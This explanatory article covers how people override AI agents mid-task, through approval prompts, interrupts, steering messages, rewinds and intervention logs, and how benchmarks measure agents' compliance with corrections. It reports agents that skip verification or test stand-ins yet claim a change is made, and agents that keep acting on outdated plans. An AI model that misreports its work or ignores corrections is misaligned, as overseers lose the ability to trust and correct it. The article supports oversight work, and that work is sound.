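# Human overrides of AI agents in mid-task: how supervisors redirect and correct decisions, and where human review fails

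## What does it mean to override an agent in the middle of a task?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated trading programs. A supervisor is a person who watches an agent at work and can change what it does next. An override is an intervention that stops or changes the action or course the agent had chosen.

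Both law and industry rely on people being able to override AI systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. They note that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls for overseers to be able to intervene in a system and to reverse, override or disregard its outputs. They also explain that people have to oversee agents during the task, because a check of the finished output can miss errors or come after a costly or irreversible action. Nor is testing in advance enough, they add, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has spelled out.

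### The agent's loop

The usual description of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes an agent that acts in numbered steps. At each step the agent has a history of all its past actions and observations. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation, gives each available action a probability, and the agent draws one. The environment returns a new observation, the action and observation are added to the history, and the next step begins. For an agent that runs on a language model, the history is mostly text and the actions are mostly calls to tools, such as a search engine or a payment form.

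For example, a researcher might ask an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon on a budget of 1,500 euros. The agent can read the researcher's email and calendar, search for flights and hotels, pay by card and send messages. It has to register the researcher, buy a ticket, book a hotel and tell the organisers the arrival time. The main programme runs from Tuesday to Thursday, so the agent chooses a cheap, non-refundable flight that lands on Monday evening. But the organisers have also asked the researcher to speak at a workshop on Monday morning. Their email is in the inbox, but only the researcher has read it.

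The researcher, who is the supervisor here, can intervene before the agent pays. Refusing the fare or naming a Sunday flight instead takes a few seconds. The researcher can also intervene during an action, since many actions take time. For example, a booking form has several pages, and a robot arm needs a second or two to reach for a part. Stopping halfway may leave a reserved seat or an object hanging in a gripper, which somebody has to deal with. Once the payment has gone through, nobody can replace the purchase, but the task is still open and the researcher can override the actions that follow, for example by paying for an earlier flight and having the agent book the hotel from Sunday.

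### What counts as an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a formal version of the definition. It distinguishes the agent's own policy, called the virtual policy, from the pattern of actions that actually reaches the world, called the empirical policy. The two are identical in an ordinary model of an agent, but this model adds a function that can change the virtual policy into the empirical one. The function also covers changes nobody intended, such as those caused by a robot's damaged motor. An override is the case where a supervisor makes the change on purpose.

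Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, reduce an override to two items: the number of a step, and the action to put in its place. Their test bed is the simulated back office of an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. The software restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen step, runs the replacement action and lets the same agent carry on alone. (The supervisors in this experiment are AI models too, so its numbers say nothing direct about people.) To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis also rerun the agent's original action from the same point, and subtract:

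effect of the override = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

They average five continuations for each term. The subtraction matters because when they picked a random step in a failed run and changed nothing, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of the reruns. Without it, a supervisor who only caused a restart would have looked useful.

Rating finished work does not count as an override, because a rating can only affect the next task. Rating may also take a different skill from intervening. Canale and Soulis asked four models to find fixes for 62 failed runs afterwards, knowing they had failed, and to step in live on the same runs without knowing how they would end. Three models showed no detectable difference between the two jobs. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate by 45.2 points in hindsight but only 30.6 points live.

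Changing the instructions before the agent starts is not an override either. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes made before an agent selects its policy, which it can adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which it cannot. If the researcher had mentioned the Monday workshop at the start, the agent would have planned the whole trip around it. An override comes after the agent has made a plan and may have carried out part of it. The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents that run on language models, because a correction typed mid-task becomes part of the agent's history and can influence every later choice.

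Permanently switching the system off ends the task and leaves nothing to correct. Orseau and Armstrong study temporary interruptions, in which the agent follows a substitute policy for a while, such as one that moves a robot away from a cliff, and then returns to its own.

### The gate

Overrides have a simple mathematical form. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, a study of people correcting robots, split the human's part into a decision about when to intervene and a decision about what to do instead. With the notation slightly simplified:

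π′(a) = g × πₕ(a) + (1 − g) × π(a)

Here a is a possible action, such as buying the Monday ticket. The agent's policy π gives the probability that the agent would choose it, and πₕ gives the probability that the human would. The gate g is the probability that the human's choice replaces the agent's at this moment. The result, π′, is the probability that the action happens. Teegavarapu and colleagues let g depend on recent history as well as the current state, so the chance of an intervention can reflect how the run has been going.

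Suppose the agent would buy the Monday ticket with probability 0.9, and the researcher, who knows about the workshop, would never buy it. If the researcher steps in with probability g = 0.3, the probability of a purchase is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the researcher watches more closely and g rises to 0.8, the probability falls to 0.18. But if the researcher has forgotten the workshop and would also buy the ticket with probability 0.9, the probability stays at 0.9 however often they step in.

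The formula mixes probabilities, so at each step the executed action comes entirely from either the human or the agent. Continuous actions, such as steering, can instead be averaged. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a robot-training method that has no gate and blends the person's corrections with the agent's actions. Blending suits small adjustments better than real disagreements. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the agent steers right, averaging their commands may send the vehicle straight into it.

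Chance, the human or the agent can control the gate. In DAgger, an older method for training an agent on an expert's choices, a weighted coin toss sets the gate at every time step. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people steer badly when control switches back and forth at random, because they no longer feel the effect of their own actions, so it gives the gate to the human. In its formula, g is 0 while the human judges the situation safe. It becomes 1 when the human judges the situation unsafe and stays at 1 until the human gives control back. In the test car, the driver took over by turning the wheel and returned control by pressing a button. The formula also allows the human to see the full situation while the agent sees only part of it, much as the researcher knows about an email the agent never opened. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues concede that the method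 does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. In other designs, the agent controls the gate and decides when to ask for help.

### From supervisory control to approval prompts

Engineers worked on this division of labour long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote about remotely operated underwater vehicles and proposed a ten-step scale that later writers called levels of automation. The scale runs from the human doing nearly the whole job to the computer doing it and deciding whether to tell the human anything. The middle levels matter most for overrides. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves; at level six it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it; at level seven it acts and reports afterwards. According to Sheridan's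 later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and he and Verplank never intended it as guidance for designers.

The wider field is called supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and receives summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. Intervening means breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to take emergency action. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing. They also noted that the supervisor of a complex, half-autonomous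 system cannot be aware of everything at once, a difficulty that recurs in later work on agents.

The contrast between levels five and six persists in current practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes in-the-loop approval checkpoints from on-the-loop monitoring. At a checkpoint, an approval prompt halts the agent until a person allows or refuses one proposed action. Under monitoring, the agent keeps going while the supervisor watches and may step in.

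In practice, they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the researcher goes to lunch, an agent that needs approval waits at the payment page, and the fare may rise in the meantime. An agent under monitoring buys the Monday ticket. Inattention therefore causes delays under approval and errors under monitoring, at least as long as people read the prompts they answer. An approval prompt sets g to 1, since nothing runs without the person's decision. But if the person accepts whatever the agent proposes, πₕ is identical to π, and the resulting behaviour is the agent's own. So only a refusal or a change counts as an override.

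Few deployments can rely on approval alone. The Singapore document states that people cannot approve each action once the chains of actions grow long, and it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as a shift from commanding to supervising. A person cannot command every step of an agent that runs for hours or days, and may have several such agents to watch. Designers therefore need rules for when an agent should pause and ask. The trip agent, for example, might search for flights freely but stop before any payment.

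### Four conditions for success

For an override to succeed, the supervisor has to notice the problem, choose a better course and act in time, and the agent has to comply. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. If each is 0.9, the override works about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), so a supervisor who is good at every part of the job can still fail often.

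What a supervisor notices depends on what they are shown. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop who receives the wrong evidence has no meaningful control. For example, a prompt that shows the researcher only a flight's price and airline omits the one fact that matters, its arrival time.

Noticing that a run is failing is also not enough to fix it, and an intervention can even do harm. In the live part of Canale and Soulis's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure and in only 3 of the 25 heading for success, so it could evidently tell them apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in slightly fewer of the failing runs, 59, but raised their success rate by 45.5 points, compared with 30.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer the complete email that the task required. When asked for a fix afterwards,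 seven models replaced that email, and the agent then succeeded in five out of five continuations, compared with one in five when it repeated its original action. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then recovered in none of the continuations, compared with three out of five when it continued from that point without the correction.

A supervisor can't override an irreversible action after the agent has taken it. If the agent asks for approval only then, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". The survey recommends that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, rather than only record that an approval button exists.

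Compliance requires that the correction take effect and that the agent then stay on the new course. Orseau and Armstrong model the first part with a formula of the same shape as the one above, but its weight is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the stop button, rather than the chance that somebody presses it. Canale and Soulis's software always executed the replacement action, so every correction took effect. But 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or a record, and an agent can still make the same mistake after reading the right document. The other supervisors more often had the agent redo the faulty operation.

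These conditions describe an event, while *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists what the overseer needs: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access, roughly the ability to know what is going on, underlies noticing and choosing well. Causal power corresponds to acting in time on an agent that complies. An overseer who has both may still fail to intervene for lack of self-control or fitting intentions. For example, a researcher may see that the flight lands too late and have the refusal button on the screen, but let the purchase go through because stopping it is too much trouble.

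## What kinds of correction can a supervisor make?

A supervisor can correct anything from one detail of an action to the whole run. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, lists the options as modifying, pausing, stopping, replanning, restricting or transferring execution. The table uses a slightly finer division that also fits software agents, ordered roughly from the narrowest correction to the widest.

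| Correction | What the supervisor must know | What the agent keeps | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action | That this action is wrong | Its plan and its grounds for the plan | It proposes something very similar |
| Edit the details | The right date, amount, recipient or file | Its plan, plus the result of the edited action | It treats its original version as still to do |
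| Substitute another action | Which step to change, and a better action for it | Its plan, plus a result it did not ask for | It makes the same mistake later |
| Reroute | Which steps the task needs, and in what order | Its findings and finished steps | Parts of the old plan survive in the new one |
| Change the goal or a constraint | What the task now requires | Findings that still apply | Finished actions conflict with the new goal |
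| Take over and hand back | How to do the work | Its goal, but an outdated picture of the situation | It acts on old information, or each side waits for the other |
| Rewind and branch | Where the run went wrong | Everything up to the checkpoint | It repeats actions that have already taken effect |
| Pause or stop | That something is wrong | Everything after a pause, only the record after a stop | An operation stays half finished |

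A correction that affects more of an agent's work does not always require more knowledge. A supervisor can stop a whole run just because something seems wrong, but to edit a payment they must know the correct payee and amount.

### Refusing, editing and substituting

Suppose the trip agent has halted before paying for the flight that lands in Lisbon on Monday evening, and the researcher remembers that the workshop is on Monday morning. The quickest reply is to refuse the payment. According to *Human-in-the-loop*, LangChain's guide to its software for building agents, the refused action never runs, and the agent receives an error message containing the person's reason. If the person gives no reason, a default message tells the agent not to retry the same call unless the user asks. For actions with outside effects, LangChain recommends a more explicit message that tells the agent whether to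 give up, ask a question or try a safer alternative.

A supervisor who simply refuses an action tells the agent only what not to do. If the six cheapest fares are all on Monday and the agent always proposes the cheapest one left, the researcher has to refuse six times before a Sunday flight comes up. The agent doesn't learn what is wrong with Monday from these refusals, even though each one is correct.

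If the researcher edits the call by changing the date to Sunday, the agent buys the Sunday ticket. The agent's history now contains a request for a Monday flight followed by a receipt for a Sunday one, and the model may respond to the mismatch by buying the Monday ticket as well. LangChain's software therefore adds a note before the receipt to tell the model that a reviewer replaced the call on purpose. The note includes the details of the call that actually ran and the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." LangChain still advises keeping edits small, because a large one can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. The edit form also has no field for a reason, so if the airline later cancels the Sunday flight, the agent has no information to suggest that it shouldn't rebook for Monday.

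A substitution replaces the proposed action with a different one. For example, the researcher could replace the payment with opening the organisers' email, so that the agent finds out about the workshop for itself. LangChain's older review mode permits this because an edit can name a different tool. In the newer mode, which the company recommends for new agents, an edit must keep the same tool. The researcher would have to refuse the payment and suggest opening the email in the message, and the agent would decide whether to do so.

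The online-shop experiment by Canale and Soulis tested only one kind of correction, the substitution of a single action. They removed free-text explanations from the replacements so that a supervisor could not also pass the agent a message. The failed runs averaged 66 steps, and the best of 13 supervisor models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although there were 5 of the 62 runs that no model could repair. The choice of step mattered a good deal. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to replace the last step of every run, its gain fell by 17.1 points. The type of action seems to have mattered less. Replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped gained 41.1 points, and those that redid the faulty operation gained 46.5, though the two groups covered different failures.

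### Rerouting and changing the goal

To reroute the agent, the researcher might write, "Read the organisers' emails first, list every session I have to attend, then find a flight that arrives the evening before the earliest one." Unlike a bare refusal, this gives the agent its next steps. The researcher has to know which steps the task needs but not which flight to buy. By following the new plan, the agent would also find a second commitment that the researcher has forgotten.

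Rerouting an agent is easiest before it has carried out any of the plan. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review screen for agents that run in a terminal. Users can edit a plan before execution starts, or ask for a targeted rewrite of a draft and give a reason. According to *AgentClick*, these reasons reduce how often users have to restate what they want, but the evidence is three walk-throughs rather than a controlled comparison.

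A supervisor can also reroute a run in progress by changing its saved state. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building an agent as a graph of connected steps, a person can mark a step as already done, and the run continues from there. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes this as a way to skip steps. It works well only if later steps do not need the skipped step's output. If the researcher skips the hotel booking to stay with a friend, a later step that sends the hotel's address to the organisers will have no address to send.

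A supervisor can change the goal or a constraint and leave the agent to work out the plan. The researcher writes "I have to be in Lisbon by Sunday night", which then applies to the flight, the hotel, the arrival time sent to the organisers and any later rebooking. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides such revisions into those that add, narrow or replace a requirement, and also considers cancelled requirements and changed priorities. Arriving by Sunday narrows the task, also booking a dinner adds to it, and flying to Porto instead of Lisbon replaces part of it. An added requirement can often leave finished work unchanged, but a narrowed or replaced one is more likely to conflict with something the agent has already done.

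The researcher needs to know only the new requirement, but it may conflict with an old one. A Sunday flight and an extra hotel night could push the trip over its 1,500-euro budget. Unless the researcher says which requirement to relax, the agent has to guess or ask.

The researcher has now corrected the same mistake in five ways. The refusal blocks one ticket, the edit changes the purchase to a better one, and the substitution gives the agent the missing fact. The new plan makes the agent look for such facts before it books, and the new constraint applies to the rest of the trip.

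### Taking over, rewinding and stopping

In a takeover, the supervisor does the work instead of the agent. With a software agent, this can be a single step. For example, the researcher buys the Sunday ticket on the airline's website and reports the purchase to the agent. LangChain's software has a "respond" reply for this, which gives the agent the person's message as though the tool had run successfully. This makes it the wrong way to refuse an action. If the researcher writes "not this one", the agent receives those words as the result of a successful purchase and may then tell the organisers to expect a Monday arrival.

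Returning control to a machine's own policy is harder, because the situation changes during the takeover. *Reasoning on Call* (2026) describes a system for robot manipulation in which an AI agent, rather than a person, takes over from the usual policy, but its procedure would also suit a human supervisor. The system suspends the policy's commands during the takeover and checks that the current subtask is complete. Before the policy resumes, the system discards its queued actions and generates new ones from fresh observations. Otherwise, the robot might reach for an object that the supervisor has just moved.

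*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover inform the person taking over of the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. When nobody has settled who is in control, each side may expect the other to act.

Rewinding uses a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state. In LangGraph, the supervisor picks a checkpoint from before the mistake and either replays the run from there or changes the saved state and starts a new branch. The steps before the checkpoint do not run again, and the original history remains alongside the new branch. The researcher could branch from just before the flight search, add the Sunday deadline and keep the conference registration. But when LangGraph runs a group of steps as a unit, by default it offers no checkpoint inside the group, so the supervisor has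 to go back to the group's start.

A checkpoint saves the agent's state but not the state of the world. If the agent has already paid for the Monday flight, a rewind removes the purchase from its history, but the researcher still owns the ticket. LangChain warns that the steps after a checkpoint run again, including requests to outside services, and may return different results. A rewind that goes back too far could therefore register the researcher for the conference twice. Zhai and colleagues propose rewinding to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and cannot be exactly undone. This keeps as much finished work as possible, although undoing actions has its own drawbacks. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, the software could rewind the shop as well, by re-running every earlier action from the start and checking that each result matched the original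 byte for byte.

Pausing or stopping the agent makes sense when the supervisor cannot yet say what is wrong. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching the response to the danger. Minor uncertainty may require only another look or a lower speed, while the loss of a critical sensor may require an immediate fallback. People react too slowly to handle many balance and collision problems, so automatic protection has to handle them.

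### How a run halts and resumes

Corrections to a single action usually depend on halting the agent just before it acts. In LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, the function that does this is called an interrupt. For the trip agent, the sequence would be:

1. The developer lists the tools that need review, which here means payments. An extra rule can narrow the list, for example to payments above a certain sum.
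2. The model proposes a payment, and the software compares the proposal with the list.
3. The payment is on the list, so the software calls the interrupt. LangGraph suspends the run and saves its state under an identifier.
4. The researcher sees the name of the tool, the proposed details and a short description.
5. The run waits, indefinitely if necessary.
6. The researcher's decision goes back with the same identifier. LangGraph loads the saved state and restarts the step that halted. This time the interrupt returns the decision instead of halting.
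7. If the researcher approved or edited the payment, it runs and its result enters the agent's history. If the researcher refused, the error message enters the history instead. The model then chooses its next action.

A task can stall if the agent waits indefinitely for a reviewer. The Amazon Web Services guideline *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* treats a missing time limit as a design error. It recommends passing the request to another reviewer or using a safe default, typically blocking the action.

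Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators* describes a different design, for software that runs scheduled data jobs. The person reviews the agent's output rather than a proposed action, and can approve it, reject it or request changes, in which case the agent uses the feedback to produce a new version. By default the reviewer can see five versions, and requesting changes to the fifth makes the task fail. The agent's process keeps running during the review and checks for a response every ten seconds, so the software does not have to save and restore the agent's working memory. However, each review occupies a worker slot that other jobs could use, for as long as the person takes to respond.

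### What can go wrong on resuming

When LangGraph resumes after an interrupt, it restarts the whole step instead of continuing from the line where it halted, so any code before the interrupt runs a second time. If the payment step reserves a seat and then asks for approval, the agent reserves one seat before the pause and another after it. The developer can prevent this by putting the reservation after the approval, moving it to a separate step, or making it idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

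LangGraph can also apply an answer to the wrong question, because it matches answers to questions by their order when one step requests several approvals. If the code requests approval for the flight and then the hotel, but skips the flight request after a restart, LangGraph could count the researcher's approval of the flight as approval of the hotel.

A badly written review rule can cancel a refusal. LangChain explains that the rule deciding whether an action needs review runs again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, the action runs and the software ignores the person's answer. For example, a developer might require approval for fares above 200 euros and have the rule look up the current fare. If the researcher refuses the Monday flight at 210 euros and the fare drops to 190 before the agent resumes, the agent buys the ticket. LangChain therefore tells developers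 that the rule must always give the same result for the same proposal.

If a supervisor sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other actions may run while the software still lists them as waiting. If the supervisor then answers again, those actions run twice.

Some problems arise because conditions outside the software change during a long pause. LangChain advises developers to have the agent recheck prices, stock and policies before it acts. If the researcher approved a fare of 140 euros in the morning and it costs 320 by the afternoon, the agent should ask again.

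### Messages that the agent reads between steps

A supervisor can also correct an agent without halting it. GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK* describes two ways to send a message to a coding agent while it is working. A steering message enters the conversation before the next call to the model, within the current turn (the work that answers one request). A queued message waits until the turn ends and then starts a new one. Queueing is the default, and GitHub recommends reserving steering for corrections.

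Neither kind of message stops an action in progress. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the call finishes before a steering message takes effect. The agent software described in OpenClaw's *Steering queue* similarly checks for steering messages only after it has run every tool call the model requested in its last reply. Suppose the model requests the payment and the email to the organisers together, and the researcher types "Sunday, not Monday" a second later. By the time the model reads this, the agent has bought the Monday ticket and told the organisers to expect a Monday arrival. A supervisor can use a steering message to reroute the agent or change its goal, but needs an approval prompt to reliably refuse an action.

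Steering lets a supervisor correct an agent without waiting for its turn to end, but the message may arrive too late. If the turn ends before the model processes the message, GitHub's software moves it to the next turn, by which time the agent may have reported the task as finished. GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. For a large change of direction, it suggests aborting the turn and starting again.

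LangChain's deployment service gives developers four ways to handle a message that arrives during a run. The software can reject the message, queue it, interrupt the run and continue from the progress so far, or roll the run back and start over with the new message. An interruption may leave a tool call unfinished, which the developer has to plan for. A rollback discards all the agent's progress but does not undo actions already taken outside the run, such as buying a ticket.

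### What a record of an override should hold

Without a good record, a correction can make the agent look better than it is. If the researcher edits the date and the trip goes well, a log of executed actions shows an agent that chose a Sunday flight. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, count a run as assisted even if the agent completes the last part alone. They recommend separate records of the periods before, during and after the intervention, with the trigger, the proposed action, the executed action and the outcome. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for controlling robots while they run, also logs why the intervention occurred. A record for the trip might read:

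| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Buy the non-refundable flight landing on Monday evening |
| Executed action | Buy the flight landing on Sunday evening |
| Trigger | Approval prompt before payment |
| Reason | The researcher speaks at a workshop on Monday morning |
| Outcome | Hotel booked from Sunday; researcher arrived in time |

The log should record the reason for an intervention carefully, because similar interventions can serve different purposes. Gao and colleagues distinguish between withdrawing a robot to protect something and showing it how to recover and finish the task. If the log records only that a person took control, nobody can later tell which interventions the robot should learn from. AWS recommends also recording the reviewer's identity and the times of the request and the reply.

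Agent frameworks differ in how much of a correction they record. Airflow stores each version of the output and the feedback on it. In LangChain's newer review mode, the agent's own message still shows the original call after an edit. A note before the result shows what ran instead, but developers can switch it off. LangChain also labels the messages that follow a refusal or a direct reply as human decisions, but not the results of approved or edited actions. The rollback option keeps the least. According to LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent*, it deletes the first run from the database completely, including the action that prompted the correction.

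## Does the agent follow a correction given mid-task?

When a supervisor replaces a single action, the software runs the replacement without relying on the agent to follow it. A message that changes the plan or the goal works only if the agent acts on it, and agents often act on only part of it. In the main test so far, the strongest model finished about half of its tasks after such a message.

### InterruptBench

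*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a set of 165 web-browser tasks for agents. The tasks use working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management pages. For each task, a language model rewrote the original request as a flawed first request and a later message that corrects it. The correction can add a missing detail, revise a wrong one or retract an unnecessary one. Together, the two parts mean the same as the original request, so the original answer key still applies.

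To decide when to insert the message, Zou and colleagues first let the agent carry out the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to a set point, by default 60% of the way through, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The agent still had its history, and its earlier changes to the website remained in place.

Their main measure is the success curve SR(k), which counts a task as complete only if the result fits the updated request:

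SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions of the message ÷ all tasks

Suppose an agent receives messages in four tasks. It completes one after 3 more actions, another after 8 and a third after 25, but never completes the fourth. SR(10) is then 50% and SR(30) is 75%.

Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, succeeded in about 50% of runs within 10 actions of an addition and 55% within 30. Only about one in ten of the runs still incomplete after 10 actions succeeded later. The other models' success rates level off at about the same point. A supervisor who sees no recovery after about 10 actions therefore has good reason to step in again.

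The table gives the share of tasks completed without the message and with it, calculated from the counts that Zou and colleagues publish.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
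| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Revisions made the most difference, because an agent working from a mistaken request almost never reaches the right answer. Retractions made the least, because an agent can often satisfy the real request while also meeting an unnecessary condition.

Some of these tasks are hard for the models anyway, so ignoring the message does not explain every failure. The benchmark does not show how many tasks the same agents would complete if they had the full request from the start, because the comparison runs gave them only the flawed request.

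For each model, the added message turned between one and five runs that would have succeeded into failures. These cases are rare partly because few runs could succeed without the message. Across the six models there were 105 such runs, and 20 of them, about one in five, failed once the message was added. Chance probably explains some of the 20, since an agent that continues twice from the same point can end up with different results. In Sonnet's four failures, the agent also took about 22 more actions on average than it had needed without the message.

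Zou and colleagues also tried spreading the necessary information over three messages. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. Each message contained something the task required, so these gains don't show that frequent interruptions help. DeepSeek completed one fewer task with three messages than with two. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but one task is a small difference.

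The best moment for a message seems to depend on the model. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through, while DeepSeek fell from 30% to 24%. Zou and colleagues conclude that stronger models can build on their earlier work, while weaker ones are hindered by it. The evidence on weaker models is limited, however, because the published results for Haiku match DeepSeek's in every column at three of the four positions, probably through a copying error.

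### Results on newer models

The models in InterruptBench date from 2025. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 programming tasks. A program played the user, introducing requirements in stages and reporting faults up to twice per stage when the agent's work failed a check. Its messages arrived between the agent's turns rather than during them, which makes the test somewhat easier than InterruptBench in that respect. In one task, the user of a drawing tool first wants connected shapes and later wants the connectors to follow a shape when someone drags it.

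When a message added a requirement the agents could not have known about, they implemented it at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. They did much worse at fixing reported faults, and only 15.4% of failed stages were fully correct after two rounds of correction. The failed stages were probably harder than average, but the repairs were also often incomplete. In 20.9% of cases where an agent fixed one requirement, another that the user had already stated was still unmet. Of the requirements that had once worked, 11.4% failed at a later check.

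Agents completed more tasks when some requirements arrived late. Across the 12 models, they completed 40.3% of tasks when they had every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of faults. GPT-6 Astra completed 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%, respectively. Part of the gain may come from the extra turns, since each message gave the agent another chance to work on the program.

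Success rates are lower in desktop software such as video editors and 3D modelling tools. In *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of tasks in which a simulated user interrupted, answered questions or asked for changes, compared with 31.6% of tasks with one fixed instruction. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap does not measure how much interruptions reduce the success rate.

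### How a correction goes wrong

One common failure is acting on an outdated assumption. In a run that Zou and colleagues describe, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland instead. The agent may acknowledge such a message but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field and report times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

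A second problem is that the work already done may not match the new goal. The trip agent might start searching for Sunday flights as soon as the researcher mentions the Monday workshop, but leave a half-completed hotel form set to Monday. Large programs have many more places where an old choice can remain. On the programming tasks that no model completed, Feng and colleagues attribute 32.4% of failures to inconsistencies between parts of the program that used the same data. On tasks that at least one model completed, the share was 2.6%.

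Agents also tend not to notice the mismatch. In 75.3% of the failed runs that Feng and colleagues examined, the agent either skipped the check a user would make or tested a stand-in for the real feature. A supervisor should therefore check the result before trusting an agent's report that it has made the change.

Other agents replan at length but take few extra actions and still fail the task. In the InterruptBench tasks that failed both with and without an addition, Haiku produced about 2,600 more tokens (pieces of words) per task after the message, and Sonnet about 1,100 more, but they took only one to three extra actions on the website.

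An agent can also handle the message but fail to return to its original task. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), users interrupted five voice agents that were reporting their results. On average, the agents resumed the report 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% of the time after a side question, although they were instructed to resume in both cases. They also had trouble tracking where they had stopped. An agent that assumes the user heard all the audio it sent may skip something the user's device never played.

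### Training a model to work out what a message changes

Different messages call for different responses. In *IHBench* (2026), another test of voice agents, the agent should continue exactly where it left off when a listener says "mm-hm", but should replace the old email address when given a new one. An agent that can't tell a comment from a change of plan will throw away good work or miss corrections.

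*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model trained to determine what a mid-task message changes, what remains valid and how the work should continue. The training examples include messages that correct a fact, change a priority, supply a new file, shorten a deadline, pause the work, ask about progress or raise something unrelated.

The model keeps its plan on a task board outside the conversation. Each entry records a piece of work, its status, its results and the entries it depends on. When a message undermines one entry, the model has to reconsider that entry and everything that depends on it, but it keeps the rest. If a message changes the objective itself, the system starts a new task and carries over whatever is still usable.

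Applied to the Lisbon trip, the method would give these results:

| Message | What changes | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm also speaking on Monday morning" | The flight, and with it the hotel dates and the arrival time for the organisers | The conference registration |
| "Book the hotel first" | The order of the remaining steps | Every result so far |
| "How far have you got?" | Nothing | Everything; the agent answers and carries on |
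| "I'm not going; plan a holiday in Porto instead" | The objective, so a new task begins | The researcher's calendar and travel details |

The message in the first row does not mention the hotel, but the hotel dates depend on the flight. An agent that changed only the flight would leave the researcher without a room on Sunday night.

The developers first trained the model on example runs and then used reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they looked for the decision where a run went wrong, such as a failure to revise an assumption. They kept the useful work up to that point and had the model practise from there with a short hint, which it does not get in normal use.

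This training directly targets the failures seen in InterruptBench, but its effect is hard to judge because *Apodex 1.1* reports benchmark results for finance, science, coding and other work as a whole, with no separate score for handling messages that arrive mid-task.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

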